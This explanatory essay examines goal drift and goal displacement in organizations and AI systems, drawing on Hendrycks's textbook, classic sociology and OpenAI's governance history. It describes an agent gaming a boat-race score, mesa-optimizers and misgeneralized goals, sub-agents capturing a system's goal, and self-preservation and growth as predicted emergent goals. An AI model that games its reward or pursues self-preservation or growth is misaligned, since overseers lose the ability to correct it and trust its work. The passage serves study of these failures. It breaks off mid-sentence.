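# Goal drift and intrasystem goals: how subgoals displace a system's purpose, in organizations and in AI

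## What does it mean to say that a system's goals drift?

Goal drift is a change over time in the goals that an agent, group or organization actually pursues. It often happens through a subgoal, an intermediate aim adopted because reaching it should help to reach a larger one. Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) gives the example of a politician who wants to improve the lives of the people in some area. More jobs usually make for better lives, so the politician works on employment. Then a company offers to build an industrial plant that will bring jobs but will probably leak toxic waste. By now the politician thinks mostly about the employment rate and approves the plant, so a policy that began as a way to help the residents may leave them worse off in some ways.

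Sociologists use the term goal displacement for the corresponding pattern in organizations, where a means or a subgoal replaces the organization's original purpose. A department starts to treat its budget as the goal, a clerk starts to follow rules for their own sake, and the organization as a whole starts to work for its own survival. Hendrycks applies the idea to AI, arguing that people could give a system exactly the right goal and still end up with one that works towards something else.

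The politician's vote could have explanations other than goal drift. The politician may still care most about the residents and have misjudged how much the waste will hurt them. Or the party may award promotions based on employment figures, so that the politician is serving a measure someone else chose badly. The goal has drifted only if the politician now values jobs for their own sake, so that good evidence about the waste would no longer change the vote. Hendrycks assumes this last case when he asks the reader to suppose that the politician has become mostly focused on employment. He does not explain at that point how the focus shifts, and theories of goal drift differ on this step.

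### What counts as a goal

An observer can say that a system has a goal when it keeps reaching the same outcome from different starting points and returns to it after a disturbance, as a thermostat does with a temperature. The goal need not exist in anyone's mind. Goal drift concerns the outcome a system's behavior tends towards, which in an organization may differ from the purpose stated in its charter.

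People pursue instrumental goals, such as money, for what they bring about, and intrinsic goals, such as a hobby, for their own sake. A subgoal starts out as instrumental but can become intrinsic, a process called intrinsification. In an example from Hendrycks, a teenager takes up a kind of music to fit in with a group and ends up enjoying it for itself.

A system can have subgoals without its goals drifting. In an OpenAI experiment that Hendrycks recounts, software agents played hide-and-seek, and the hiders were rewarded only for evading the seekers. They learned to build shelters out of nearby objects, and the shelters served that goal the whole time. The hiders' goals would have drifted if they had kept building shelters after doing so stopped helping them hide.

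An intrasystem goal is an aim of one part of a system, or the system's own upkeep and growth, as distinct from the purpose for which people set the system up. A complex adaptive system, such as an ant colony, a market or a firm, has many parts that adjust to one another and to their surroundings, which makes the behavior of the whole hard to infer from the parts. Such a system can have an emergent goal, an outcome that it reliably steers towards although nobody assigned it. During parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the number of people each infected person went on to infect seemed to hover around one, although no official had picked that number as a target. When case counts fell, people grew less cautious and the number crept back up, which made many policies surprisingly ineffective. A non-agentic account explains such an outcome by structure, feedback or selection, without any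 single agent that aims at it.

### Training, reward and AI agents

Developers set the goal of a modern AI system only indirectly, by training it. The system is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large collection of adjustable numbers. Training repeatedly runs the network on examples, scores the results and adjusts the numbers to improve the score. In the first stage of training a language model, the score measures how well the network predicts the next piece of a text. In reinforcement learning, the network acts in an environment, such as a game, and receives a number called the reward. Training then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The base objective is the quantity that training rewards, such as a game score or low prediction error.

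The base objective shapes the network, but the network need not contain it. Hendrycks points out that a network trained to solve mazes may learn a rule of thumb, such as keeping the right hand on the wall, or a general method that searches for a way through any maze. A trained model that itself searches for ways to reach an objective is a mesa-optimizer, and that objective is its mesa-objective. ("Mesa" is the opposite of "meta" here, so a mesa-optimizer is an optimizer beneath another optimizer.) We know for certain only that a mesa-objective led to good scores in training, and many different objectives could do that. A related term, goal misgeneralization, describes a system that competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. It applies whether or not the system searches internally.

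An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps. It is now usually a language model with tools and some form of memory. A person typically states the task in words, so the agent has an assigned goal in its instructions as well as whatever dispositions it acquired in training. Its behavior over a few hundred steps may not match either the assigned goal or those dispositions.

Hendrycks argues that agents' goals can drift if the agents keep adapting to their environment instead of staying fixed after training. He expects them to adapt, because people will want agents that improve over time and developers will update old systems and build new ones. An agent can also adapt without further training, because it works from a growing record of its own task, and that record can change what it does next. A company that replaces one model with another can also change the goals guiding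 its operations, even if neither model changes.

### A changed goal and a badly chosen proxy

People often cannot measure what they want, so they use a proxy they can measure. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi wanted fewer rats and paid a bounty for rat tails. Residents cut off the tails and let the rats go, and some people bred rats for their tails. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a spot where it could hit three targets again and again. It crashed into other boats, set its own on fire and never finished the race, but it scored more points than it would have by following the course.

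Hendrycks tells both stories as cases of proxy gaming, and neither requires a goal to drift. The agent was rewarded for points throughout, and the residents of Hanoi wanted the bounty. The mistake was in choosing the measure, before anyone had acted on it. A bad proxy can fail even when nobody exploits it. Hendrycks cites a 2019 study of hospital software that used patients' past healthcare costs to estimate how ill they were. Less money is spent on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the software identified fewer than half of the black patients it should have marked for extra care.

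BlueDot's *What is AI alignment*, an introduction from an organization that runs AI safety courses, uses X for what a person truly wants, X′ for what the person specifies for the system, and X″ for what the system then pursues. A bad proxy is a gap between X and X′, or outer misalignment, and a gap between X′ and X″ is inner misalignment. Drift is a kind of inner misalignment in which X″ matches or nearly matches X′ at first and then moves away from it. A mesa-optimizer that came out of training with the wrong objective also has a gap between X′ and X″, but that gap was there from the beginning.

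In practice, subgoals and proxies can be hard to tell apart. The politician's subgoal, the employment rate, is also a figure the politician can look up every month, unlike quality of life. A subgoal that displaces the original goal may well be a proxy that the pursuer picked up along the way. A better top-level measure would have helped in Hanoi, where the officials at the top set the proxy, but it would do little for the politician, whose top-level goal was already the right one.

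### Four passages, several processes

Hendrycks discusses goal drift in four places in the textbook, under different headings that do not all cover the same thing.

Hendrycks warns that Section 1.5.2, "Goal Drift", is the most speculative part of his discussion. He notes that individuals gain and lose desires over a lifetime and that societies' values also change, sometimes for the worse, as in Nazi Germany and the United States during the Red Scare of 1947 to 1957. He then discusses intrinsification. People usually receive money along with things they enjoy, and experiments suggest that in adults, merely receiving money can activate the brain's reward system. Similarly, an AI model in reinforcement learning might start to seek conditions that have often accompanied success. Finally, he considers a society full of AI agents, which might imitate one another and set off feedback loops, or face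 competition in which agents with some goals multiply and agents with others die out.

Some of these analogies are closer than others. The findings on money do concern a means that turns into something like an end. The two political cases show that a society's values can get worse, which few people doubt. But neither shows a subgoal displacing an original goal, and it is hard to say what original goal the United States had. Competition is different because it can shift the mix of goals in a population without changing any individual agent.

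Section 3.2.6, "Tail Risk: Emergent Goals", mostly concerns what happens inside one system. It uses "emergent goals" to mean goals that differ from the explicit objectives people give an AI. Hendrycks names two sources, mesa-optimization and intrinsification, and adds that goals from intrinsification could take precedence until the system no longer pursues its original objective in practice. He also describes drift as a drawback of adaptability, and concludes that adaptive agents will need constant supervision well beyond the early stages of deployment.

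Hendrycks's clearest example of a mesa-optimizer is a large language model that picks up a new task from a handful of examples in its prompt, with no further training. Some researchers argue that the model is then doing something like training a much simpler model internally. Hendrycks notes that the inner objective and the training objective are clearly related in this case, but says that the relation is unknown in general. The passage therefore establishes that optimizers can arise inside trained models, but not how far their objectives stray from the training objective.

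The politician example comes from section 5.3.1, which lists lessons from the study of complex systems. One lesson is that "Systems Often Develop Subgoals Which Can Supersede the Original Goal". Hendrycks argues that a system with a large goal breaks it into subgoals. In a simple mechanical system, reaching all the subgoals may amount to reaching the goal. But a complex system is more than the sum of its parts, so breaking the goal down can distort it, and the system may get sidetracked by one subgoal and come to treat it as an end in itself. He thinks AI agents will probably split up long-term goals in this way and hand some of the pieces to other agents. People can therefore specify their objectives correctly, he writes, "without any guarantee that systems will implement these in practice."

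That argument treats two different failures as one. In the first, every department of a company might meet its target without putting itself first, yet the company fails because the targets did not add up to what it needed. In the second, the targets may be sensible, but one department gains control and turns the company to its own ends. Most of the examples in the passage are of the second kind, such as a bureaucratic department that captures power or subordinates who overthrow the leader who appointed them. But the premise that a whole is more than the sum of its parts supports only the worry about the first kind. It does not explain why one part would grow at the expense of the rest.

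Section 7.5.3, on evolution, comes closer to giving one. Hendrycks argues that natural selection favors whatever information gets copied most, and that what helps the information spread can harm the larger thing that carries it. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, have their own DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. A mitochondrial gene that benefits females can therefore spread even if it harms males. Some gut bacteria live harmlessly in their host until antibiotics upset the balance, then multiply and harm it. He calls this intrasystem goal conflict, in which the interests of subsystems clash and the whole system functions less well. The system loses unity of purpose, meaning alignment at all levels of its internal organization. An AI agent that assigns parts of its goal to sub-agents could also lose it if the sub-agents take over and replace its goal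 with their own. He says this could happen even when the people in charge have specified the goal correctly and the system has understood it.

The third illustration in that section is OpenAI, with the 2017 power struggle that led to Elon Musk's exit, the 2020 disagreements after which some employees left to found Anthropic, and the board's attempt to fire Sam Altman in 2023. It fits the definition loosely at best. People disagreed about who should run the company and how, and Hendrycks does not identify any information whose spread harmed the company. The biological cases fit well, but they don't show a change of goals. A mitochondrial gene's interests differed from those of the males all along, and the organism's behavior shifts as the gene spreads.

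Sorted by what has to change, the four passages contain at least five processes.

| Process | Sections | What changes | What can stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| A means becomes an end within one learner | 1.5.2, 3.2.6 | What the learner seeks for its own sake | The assigned goal |
| Training produces a different objective | 3.2.6 | The situation, which brings an old mismatch to light | The model |
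| Subgoals fail to add up | 5.3.1 | The way the task is divided | Everyone's loyalty to the overall goal |
| One part captures the whole | 5.3.1, 7.5.3 | Who or what controls the system | The goals of every part |
| Selection favors some goals over others | 1.5.2, 7.5.3 | Which agents, or which pieces of information, are common | The goals of each agent |

Most people would understand drift as a means becoming an end. Under the broad definition, capture and selection also count, since the system as a whole comes to pursue something new even if no part of it does. Subgoals that never added up to the system's purpose are a planning error, unless the gap between them and the purpose widens as the work goes on. A wrong objective that a model learned in training is not drift, although it can look like a change of goals to an observer when the model first encounters an unfamiliar situation.

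### Where the lesson comes from

The best-known wording of the idea comes from *Systemantics* (Gall, 1975), a humorous book of axioms about why large systems fail. Gall, an American physician, wrote mostly about human organizations such as governments, railways, universities and the post office. Two of his axioms are "Systems Develop Goals Of Their Own The Instant They Come Into Being" and "Intrasystem Goals Come First". His example is the United Nations, which by his account suspended its work on drought, détente and desert oil for a day to debate whether its employees should keep flying first class.

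Gall distinguishes the purpose that a designer or manager states, the function that the system actually performs, and the goals of the system itself. He ranks the urge to maintain itself first among the system's own goals. He initially says that a system has a will to live, but then, anticipating objections from philosophers, claims only that it behaves as if it had one.

Gall's argument for these inner goals is weak, though. He infers them from inertia, claiming that a system that carries on regardless of circumstances must be pursuing goals of its own. His example is the Selective Service System, the American conscription agency, which went on registering young men long after the draft had ended. But standing orders and a supply of forms are enough to explain that. A system with survival as a goal would also change its methods when someone tried to close it down, and look for a new mission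 when the old one lapsed. Some organizations do behave this way, but the draft example doesn't show it.

Nobody counted cases, either. Gall argues by anecdote, and the catalog entry printed in the book reads "Anecdotes, facetiae, satire". Judge (1980), in *Why Systems Fail and Problems Sprout Anew*, reviewed the book for people who work with international organizations. The review lists the two axioms as numbers 20 and 21 and adds more stories of the same kind. In one, an office in a major agency spent many years preparing issues of a "current bibliography", and its budget was regularly approved, although nobody had ever arranged to publish or distribute them. Such stories cannot show how common the pattern is, because nobody collects stories about offices that did what they were set up to do.

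By 2022, writers on AI safety were citing Gall's axioms and using the example of a bureaucratic department that captures its company. Some also claimed that systems theorists had predicted mesa-optimization in general terms decades before it was named. That claim overstates the similarity. Gall wrote about existing systems that act in their own interest, whereas a training procedure finds a mesa-optimizer because it scores well. In both cases the system's actual objective differs from its official one, but the reasons have little in common. Hendrycks's claim is also weaker than Gall's, which makes it easier to defend but harder to test. Gall wrote in *Systemantics* that every system immediately acquires its own goals and that these come first, while Hendrycks writes in his textbook that systems "often" develop subgoals, which "can" supersede the original goal.

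By 2023 the AI version of the argument also included predictions about which goals would emerge. Two of them, self-preservation and growth, seem to appear across very different complex adaptive systems. Natural selection drives organisms towards both, and most bureaucracies and companies act to preserve themselves and expand. Growth was already among Gall's axioms; number 4 in Judge's list is that systems tend to grow and, as they grow, to encroach. A cruder kind of selection may partly explain the pattern in organizations. Agencies and firms that neglected their own upkeep have mostly disappeared, so self-preservation would be common among the survivors even if most organizations had no such tendency when they were founded.

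## What has been observed when organizations lose sight of their purpose?

Decades before Gall collected his anecdotes, sociologists were studying how organizations came to neglect their purpose. Most followed one organization closely, so their work shows more about how displacement happens than about how often it does. They disagree about the cause, which some attribute to leaders protecting their jobs and others to habit or powerful outsiders.

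### Party leaders and their offices

Robert Michels wrote *Political Parties* (1911) to explain why socialist parties that demanded democracy for the whole country did not practice it themselves. His main case was the German Social Democratic Party, the first socialist party in the world with a million members. Michels had been an active member from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024).

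In *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from his book, Michels begins by noting that ten thousand members cannot meet regularly in one place, and that no speaker could make himself heard if they did. So the members have to delegate, and at first they control their delegates closely. One league of Italian farm workers required a four-fifths majority to elect its chief, and he could not open wage talks until every member had signed a written authority. Some early English trade unions filled their posts by rotation or by lot.

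These arrangements broke down as the work became harder. Wage bargaining and labor law take skill, so the organizations began to hire and train full-time officials. From 1906 the German party ran a school in Berlin for people who wanted posts in the party or the unions. Michels reports that of 141 students, 52 already worked for the movement, 49 got a post as soon as the course ended, and 40 had to go back to manual labor. He writes that some of those 40 resented the party for this.

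Early party representatives kept their ordinary jobs and earned little or nothing from politics. Salaried officials had more to lose, and Michels describes several ways they protected their positions. In some towns, the leaders took turns nominating one another as delegates to the party congress. When young socialists started their own movement, the party and union leaders first disapproved of it and then took it over through a committee on which they held eight of the twelve seats.

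Michels summarized this as a law: "Who says organization, says oligarchy." He attributed oligarchy more to the technical need for leaders than to their selfishness, though readers often remember him for the second explanation. Even leaders with no interest in power would acquire it, he argued, because the members could not run a large organization without them.

The law concerns who controls a party, however, and a party that a few people control might still pursue what the many want. Michels claims that the goal changes too, and that the normal growth of an organization leaves even the most revolutionary party with an "indelible stamp of conservatism." He also reports that the party's radicals accepted an argument for giving up internal democracy if it ever conflicted with organization, on the grounds that organization was the only means to socialism. That argument comes close to treating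 a means as an end. But his most concrete evidence, such as the rota of delegates and the committee seats, is about control, and it does not show that the leaders had stopped wanting socialism.

Michels's handling of cases that seem to contradict his law is also a problem. In 1905 miners in the Ruhr went on strike against the wishes of their union leaders. Michels answers that the leaders had been threatening the mine owners with a strike for months, so the miners assumed they had approval. When leaders give way to their members, he usually reads it as a maneuver to keep younger rivals out. It is hard to see what a party could do that would count against the law. He does concede that members can replace their leaders, though he thinks they will always need leaders of some kind.

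The German party was a good place to look for oligarchy because its members believed in democracy and had rules meant to protect it, but it was a poor basis for a law about every organization. The encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert* says that Michels's work for the revolutionary cause had interfered with his academic career, so he was not a detached observer. According to Tolbert and Hiatt, much of the later research has examined whether oligarchy is inevitable and which conditions encourage or suppress it. Even Jacobin, which calls Michels a flawed theorist, accepts that professional functionaries tend to dominate large parties, a claim that is easier to defend than an iron law.

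### Rules, allies and a disease with a vaccine

In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the American sociologist Robert Merton argued that a bureaucracy works only if ordinary officials follow its rules reliably, so it trains them to do so and rewards them for it. As a result, officials can become so attached to the rules that they apply them even when doing so defeats the rules' purpose.

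In Merton's account, the change happens mainly through habit. Career incentives contribute, since promotion and pensions reward obedience, but the account does not require anyone to gain from the change. It is the closest of the classic accounts to intrinsification. It also has the least systematic evidence, because Merton wrote a theoretical essay with illustrations and did not study a particular office.

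Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) is a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that Congress created in 1933 to control floods, generate power and develop a poor region of the South. The agency needed local support and got it partly by giving the region's agricultural colleges and established farm organizations a large say in its farm program. These groups became its allies, but they also steered the program towards the farmers they already served, who were generally better off. Selznick called this process co-optation. An organization takes powerful outsiders into its decision-making to avert a threat from them, and its policy changes as a result.

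The agency's staff may have wanted the same things before and after the bargain. They may also have been right to make it, if the alternative was an agency with no farm program or no agency at all. The outcome counts as displacement only if the agency gave away more than it needed to, or later defended the concession as if it had been the aim. We can't tell from a single case what would have happened to the agency without the bargain.

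In *The Volunteers* (1957), David Sills studied the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which had a nationwide network of volunteers who raised money to fight polio. When the Salk vaccine proved effective in 1955, the foundation still had a large organization, but polio was disappearing. In 1958, the year after the book came out, the foundation announced a wider program that included birth defects, and it survives today as the March of Dimes.

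Sociologists call this goal succession. The foundation had paid for much of the work that produced the polio vaccine, so it did not neglect polio to keep itself going. It then used its volunteer network for another medical cause, which may well have been better than disbanding the network and leaving someone else to build a new one. Still, an organization that only wanted to survive would have done much the same. The choice of a new cause shows that the foundation could survive without its first purpose, but not that survival had been its real purpose all along.

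### Schools that people judge by test scores

Bureaucracies that produce a lot of data let researchers look beyond a single organization. In *Goal displacement*, Bohte and Meier (2000) studied schools in Texas. They write that overseers of public agencies use outputs as proxies, such as the number of inspections or criminal cases solved, because these are easier to count than the prevention of workplace discrimination or the protection of the environment. A school can raise its average test score by teaching better or by finding reasons for its weakest pupils to miss the test.

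Bohte and Meier call the result organizational cheating and treat it as a form of goal displacement. In the terms used here, it looks more like the rat bounty in Hanoi, because someone above the school chose the measure, and a teacher who cheats may still care about learning but fear for her job. One way to test whether teachers' goals have drifted would be to stop attaching consequences to the scores. Teachers who had only been responding to pressure would go back to teaching as they had before, while those whose goals had drifted would keep drilling for the test.

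*Bad Apples or Bad Orchards?*, a study of cheating in Georgia elementary schools, finds that explanations centered on individual teachers are inadequate, especially for large outbreaks. It analyzes administrative and survey data, then uses archival material to interpret the patterns. Scandals tended to arise when the decision to break the rules moved to higher levels of the school bureaucracy. This supports an organizational explanation rather than one based on a few dishonest individuals, but here too, people in authority had set a target and attached consequences to it.

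Schools are also unusual in having a single number that everyone watches. Most political parties, charities and companies have no measure as clear-cut as a standardized test, so we can't infer how often they abandon their purposes from the rate of cheating in Georgia or Texas schools.

### OpenAI's changes of structure

Mission drift is the gradual movement of an organization away from its social purpose, often towards commercial success. Charities that start to earn money are a continuing concern for researchers who study it, and OpenAI is currently the most prominent example. It was founded in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab that would benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." Under its certificate of incorporation, it would also seek to open source technology for the public benefit "when applicable."

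The lab then ran short of money. According to The Elysian, it had raised only $137 million after three years, while Google, Amazon and Meta had greatly increased their efforts. In 2019 it created a for-profit company that could sell shares to investors and give shares to employees, with the nonprofit still in control. The company capped investors' returns and would pass anything above the cap to the nonprofit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*'s survey of AI law, reports that OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation." Under the partnership agreement, managers also had to put the charitable purpose ahead of profit.

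The cap was loose. Microsoft initially invested $1 billion, and The Fletcher School gives the limit on its return as 100 times that amount, so Microsoft could have received $100 billion before the cap took effect. Until then, the cap gave Microsoft no reason to want less profit than an ordinary investor would.

OpenAI explained the change by saying that its mission required more capital than donations could provide. By that explanation, money is a subgoal in the strict sense. After the crisis of 2023, a new board gave the same reason when it announced that the mission would take far more capital (Chicago Booth Review, *Profit or Purpose?*, 2025).

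In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. One director later said the board had wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft. Altman returned within a few days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left.

In late 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to overhaul its structure. The plan put at stake the nonprofit's undisputed control, the caps on returns to investors and employees, and managers' legal duty to put safety before profit (Weiss, 2026, *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*). In an open letter, former employees and outside experts asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the change (AI Safety Newsletter, *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*). They had few other options, because normally only a nonprofit's directors and the state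 attorney general can sue to enforce the directors' duties.

In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a revised plan under which the nonprofit would stay in control and the for-profit company would become a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, the board of such a corporation has to balance the financial interests of its stockholders, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Courts rarely second-guess how directors strike that balance. Formally, managers who previously had to put the mission first would now weigh it against these other interests.

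How much control the nonprofit kept is less clear. Fortune (2026) reports that it ceded almost three-quarters of its control to private investors and employees. But according to Longterm Wiki, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds shares that give it the exclusive power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Both could be true if Fortune's figure refers to ownership. The same wiki entry notes that seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sit on the company's board, so nearly everyone with the power to overrule the company also helps run it.

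Fortune also found that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. In the new version, the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The change is weak evidence that OpenAI's priorities have shifted, although it has attracted attention as a sign of that. The former director who defended the 2023 firing described the mission in almost the same words, also without "safely," while arguing that the mission should come first.

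### Competition or the people with a stake?

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* attributes OpenAI's 2019 change to competition, since the company needed capital to keep up with better-funded rivals. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to focus more on safety, but they too were soon speaking of the "necessity of commercialization." Hendrycks thinks that many employees at both companies sincerely care about safety but that their values "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures."

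The same chapter discusses industrial disasters that Hendrycks also links to competition. Ford planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing rushed an updated airliner to market to compete with Airbus, and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. Both companies existed to make money from the beginning, so these disasters show competition weakening a safety constraint rather than replacing a purpose, for which OpenAI is the better example.

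But Hendrycks overstates the OpenAI case by describing it in evolutionary terms. Later in the textbook, he acknowledges that no selection took place, and that the researchers changed course because they expected to fall behind otherwise. Expectations can be mistaken, and people can refuse to act on them. If rivals had driven a cautious OpenAI out of business and a less cautious lab had replaced it, that would have been selection. Anthropic's similar path is some further evidence that competition played a role, but it is weaker evidence than an independent case would be, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and faced the same rivals.

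*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Suppose a public company avoids a profitable but harmful practice, and a bidder who plans to adopt it offers shareholders a good price. A shareholder might be willing to give up $1,000 to prevent the harm. But if she holds one vote in a million and weighs the harm by her share of the decision, it counts for a tenth of a cent, and a gain of $10 is enough to make her sell. Most of the others reason the same way, so the bidder wins even if nearly all of them would have preferred the company to keep avoiding the practice. Directors who foresee this adopt the practice themselves to keep control. Hart and Zingales call this process amoral drift.

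The theory does not fit OpenAI without changes, because OpenAI is a private company whose nonprofit board did not answer to shareholders. So the chapter adds a group it calls superstakeholders, meaning people and firms that the company depends on and that also have a large stake in its future profits. Microsoft supplied much of the money, and the employees had skills that OpenAI could not easily replace. In November 2023 the board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but it lost the conflict that followed. This resembles what Selznick saw in Tennessee. OpenAI had bought the cooperation it needed with a share of the profits, and those it had paid could then put pressure on its decisions.

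The weak point in this example is that we don't know why OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. They stood to lose money if the company collapsed, but they may also have liked Altman or thought the board had misjudged what the mission required. Some of OpenAI's critics have interests too. Elon Musk, who sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its nonprofit mission, was an early funder but also owns a rival company.

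*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* predicts that Anthropic will probably drift towards profit as well. Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation for longer than OpenAI, and a trust with no financial mandate can elect a majority of its directors. According to the chapter, this will probably not be enough, partly because trustees serve for only one year and two of the first five had left without being replaced when it was written. Research on companies controlled by foundations, which are more common in Europe, is somewhat more encouraging. It suggests that these firms do reasonably well financially and may be better at resisting short-term pressure for profit, although scholars disagree about how long such arrangements last. A fair test of this prediction at Anthropic would require people to agree in advance on what counts as drift, since otherwise any commercial decision could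 be counted as confirmation.

### Telling displacement from adaptation

An organization that never changed its aims would often be a bad one. The polio foundation would have helped nobody by raising money indefinitely to fight a disease that had nearly disappeared. OpenAI's defenders can argue that a lab without the money to train leading models would have had little influence over how AI turned out, so taking investment was the only way to pursue the original mission. The argument may be wrong, but a sensible organization would change its methods for that kind of reason.

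The most useful evidence comes from situations where the means and the purpose conflict. As long as more revenue also helps the mission, a company devoted to the mission and one devoted to revenue will do the same things. They will act differently when a profitable product is probably unsafe. In Michels's party, the equivalent would be a strike with a good chance of advancing socialism but also of emptying the treasury. If an organization sometimes gives up a substantial amount of the means for the sake of its purpose, that purpose has not been displaced, whatever the organization's legal form, but if it never does so, even when it would have to give up little, the purpose probably has been displaced.

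Such a test needs several conflicts, because one decision can have many explanations. Outsiders also need to know what the options were, and they often don't. A second kind of evidence is what happens once the original reason for a change has gone. A charity that takes up commercial work to survive a bad year and drops it when donations recover has adapted. But if it keeps expanding that work and starts to cut the programs the work was meant to fund, the commercial work has displaced the charity's purpose.

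How people made the change also matters, but mainly to whether it was legitimate. Party members can vote freely for a new program, and a foundation's donors can agree to a new cause. A change is more suspicious when the people who approve it also profit from it, as when employees with shares support a more commercial structure, though they might still be right about what the mission needs. And members who have come to value their organization too highly could vote unanimously for a change that displaces its purpose.

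It is easier to tell whether an organization has drifted from its purpose when that purpose was specific. Anyone can check whether a foundation still funds polio research, but it is much harder to show that a company has stopped trying to benefit humanity, because nearly any successful product can count as a benefit. OpenAI's early commitment to openness was more definite, and The Fletcher School describes making findings public and royalty-free as part of the original purpose. If so, secrecy would be a departure from that purpose. But if openness was only a way to benefit the public, OpenAI could drop it for good reasons, such as a fear of misuse, without changing its purpose.

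These cases don't show what proportion of organizations go through displacement. Like Gall's anecdotes, most of them attracted attention because something seemed to have gone wrong or at least changed. In a better study, researchers would choose a sample of organizations when they were founded, record each one's purpose and intended means, and follow all of them for decades, including the ones that closed. They would also have to set the criteria for displacement before anyone knew the results.

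Some large organizations do keep to their purpose. The World Health Organization began an intensive campaign against smallpox in 1967 and kept at it until it declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Hendrycks cites the campaign for a different reason, as a success against a difficult problem. Charities that finish their work and close are hard to study because no staff remain to interview. Nobody may think to study an organization that keeps its old mission statement while quietly working for something else. We therefore can't tell from the published cases whether displacement is more or less common than it looks.

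## How can a system leave its goal without anyone deciding that it should?

The organizations that sociologists have studied rarely decided to abandon their purpose. Their members made smaller choices, many of them reasonable, which displaced the purpose over time. Division of labor, selection among the parts of a system and a gradual lowering of standards can each have this effect. Simple arithmetic shows how these processes work and when they stop.

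### Division of labor

Suppose a region builds n industrial plants, each employing 100 people, and the plants change residents' welfare by n − 0.1n² (the numbers are invented). The n is the benefit of the jobs, 1 per plant. The 0.1n² is the harm from pollution, which grows faster than the number of plants because each new plant also worsens the damage from the earlier ones.

| Plants | Jobs | Welfare | Change from the latest plant |
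|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 2.5 | +0.1 |
| 6 | 600 | 2.4 | −0.1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 12 | 1,200 | −2.4 | −1.3 |

Now suppose the region leaves the decision to an employment office and judges the office by the number of jobs. This works well up to the fifth plant. An auditor who checked the record at that point would find that welfare had risen every time employment did. From the sixth plant on, each new plant does more harm than good, even though the office's figures keep improving. The office still has its original subgoal, but that subgoal no longer serves the larger goal, and the gap between them widens with every plant.

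An environment office that looked only at pollution would do no better overall, because it would allow no plants and leave welfare at zero. If the region has both offices, the number of plants depends on which has more influence, and only someone who weighs jobs against pollution has a reason to stop at five. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives a real example of such a conflict. In 2010, to help the dairy industry, the US Department of Agriculture ran a campaign urging Americans to eat more cheese. Meanwhile, the Food and Drug Administration was urging them to eat less saturated fat, and therefore less cheese.

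James March and Herbert Simon explained in *Organizations* (1958) why people in a department come to see its subgoal as the whole job. No one person can pursue the goal of a large organization, so the organization divides it up. The members of a department then work on one piece, read reports about it and talk mostly to colleagues who work on it too. This can happen without anyone becoming selfish. An employment official who cares about the river as much as anyone may still overlook it, because the reports about it go to another office.

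Incentives can make the problem worse. In a 1991 economics paper, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied what they called the multitask problem, in which an employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. If the employer pays more for the measured tasks, the worker takes effort away from the others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a teacher divides ten hours between test practice and everything else, and that the value to the pupils is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. Five hours of each gives 25. If a bonus for test scores moves the teacher to nine hours of practice and one of everything else, the value falls to 9. A fixed salary can therefore work better than a bonus, provided the teacher is willing to do both kinds of work without the bonus.

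Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a bonus for the first kind no longer draws effort away from the second. But this creates the kind of separate departments that worried March and Simon. An employer who does this still needs someone to check whether the two kinds of work together serve the organization's goal.

The same result can arise without a superior who divides up a goal. Suppose the region consists of twelve towns, each of which may build one plant. A town keeps all the benefit of its plant but bears only a twelfth of the pollution. Even the last plant, which does 2.3 of damage to the region, harms the town that builds it by only about 0.2 and benefits it by 1. So every town builds, and each ends up with a welfare of −0.2, worse off than if none had built. Hendrycks describes overfishing in similar terms.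 Each fisher does better by continuing to fish, although none wants the fish to run out.

The problem depends on the plants' side effects. If the plants did not pollute, the office that maximized jobs would also maximize welfare, and the region could divide the work as it liked. The problem also disappears if someone can measure the damage and subtract it from the score of the office that causes it. The fifth plant does 0.9 of damage and the sixth does 1.1, so the office would then stop at five. The faulty subgoal would also do no harm if the region ran out of suitable sites after four plants.

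### Selection among parts

Division of labor can explain why an office pushes its subgoal too far, but not why one kind of office should become more common than another. Natural selection offers an explanation, and it does not apply only to living things. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* uses three conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, which it treats as necessary and sufficient for evolution by natural selection:

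- Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
- Retention: later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: different variants propagate at different rates.

Fitness here means only the rate of propagation. Hendrycks notes that sea sponges are neither quick nor clever but have been reproducing for hundreds of millions of years. An organization would meet all three conditions if some offices put more effort than others into their own growth, new offices copied the habits of old ones, and offices that were good at winning budgets served as the model more often.

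The population geneticist George Price derived an equation in the 1970s for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Hendrycks's textbook gives it in this form:

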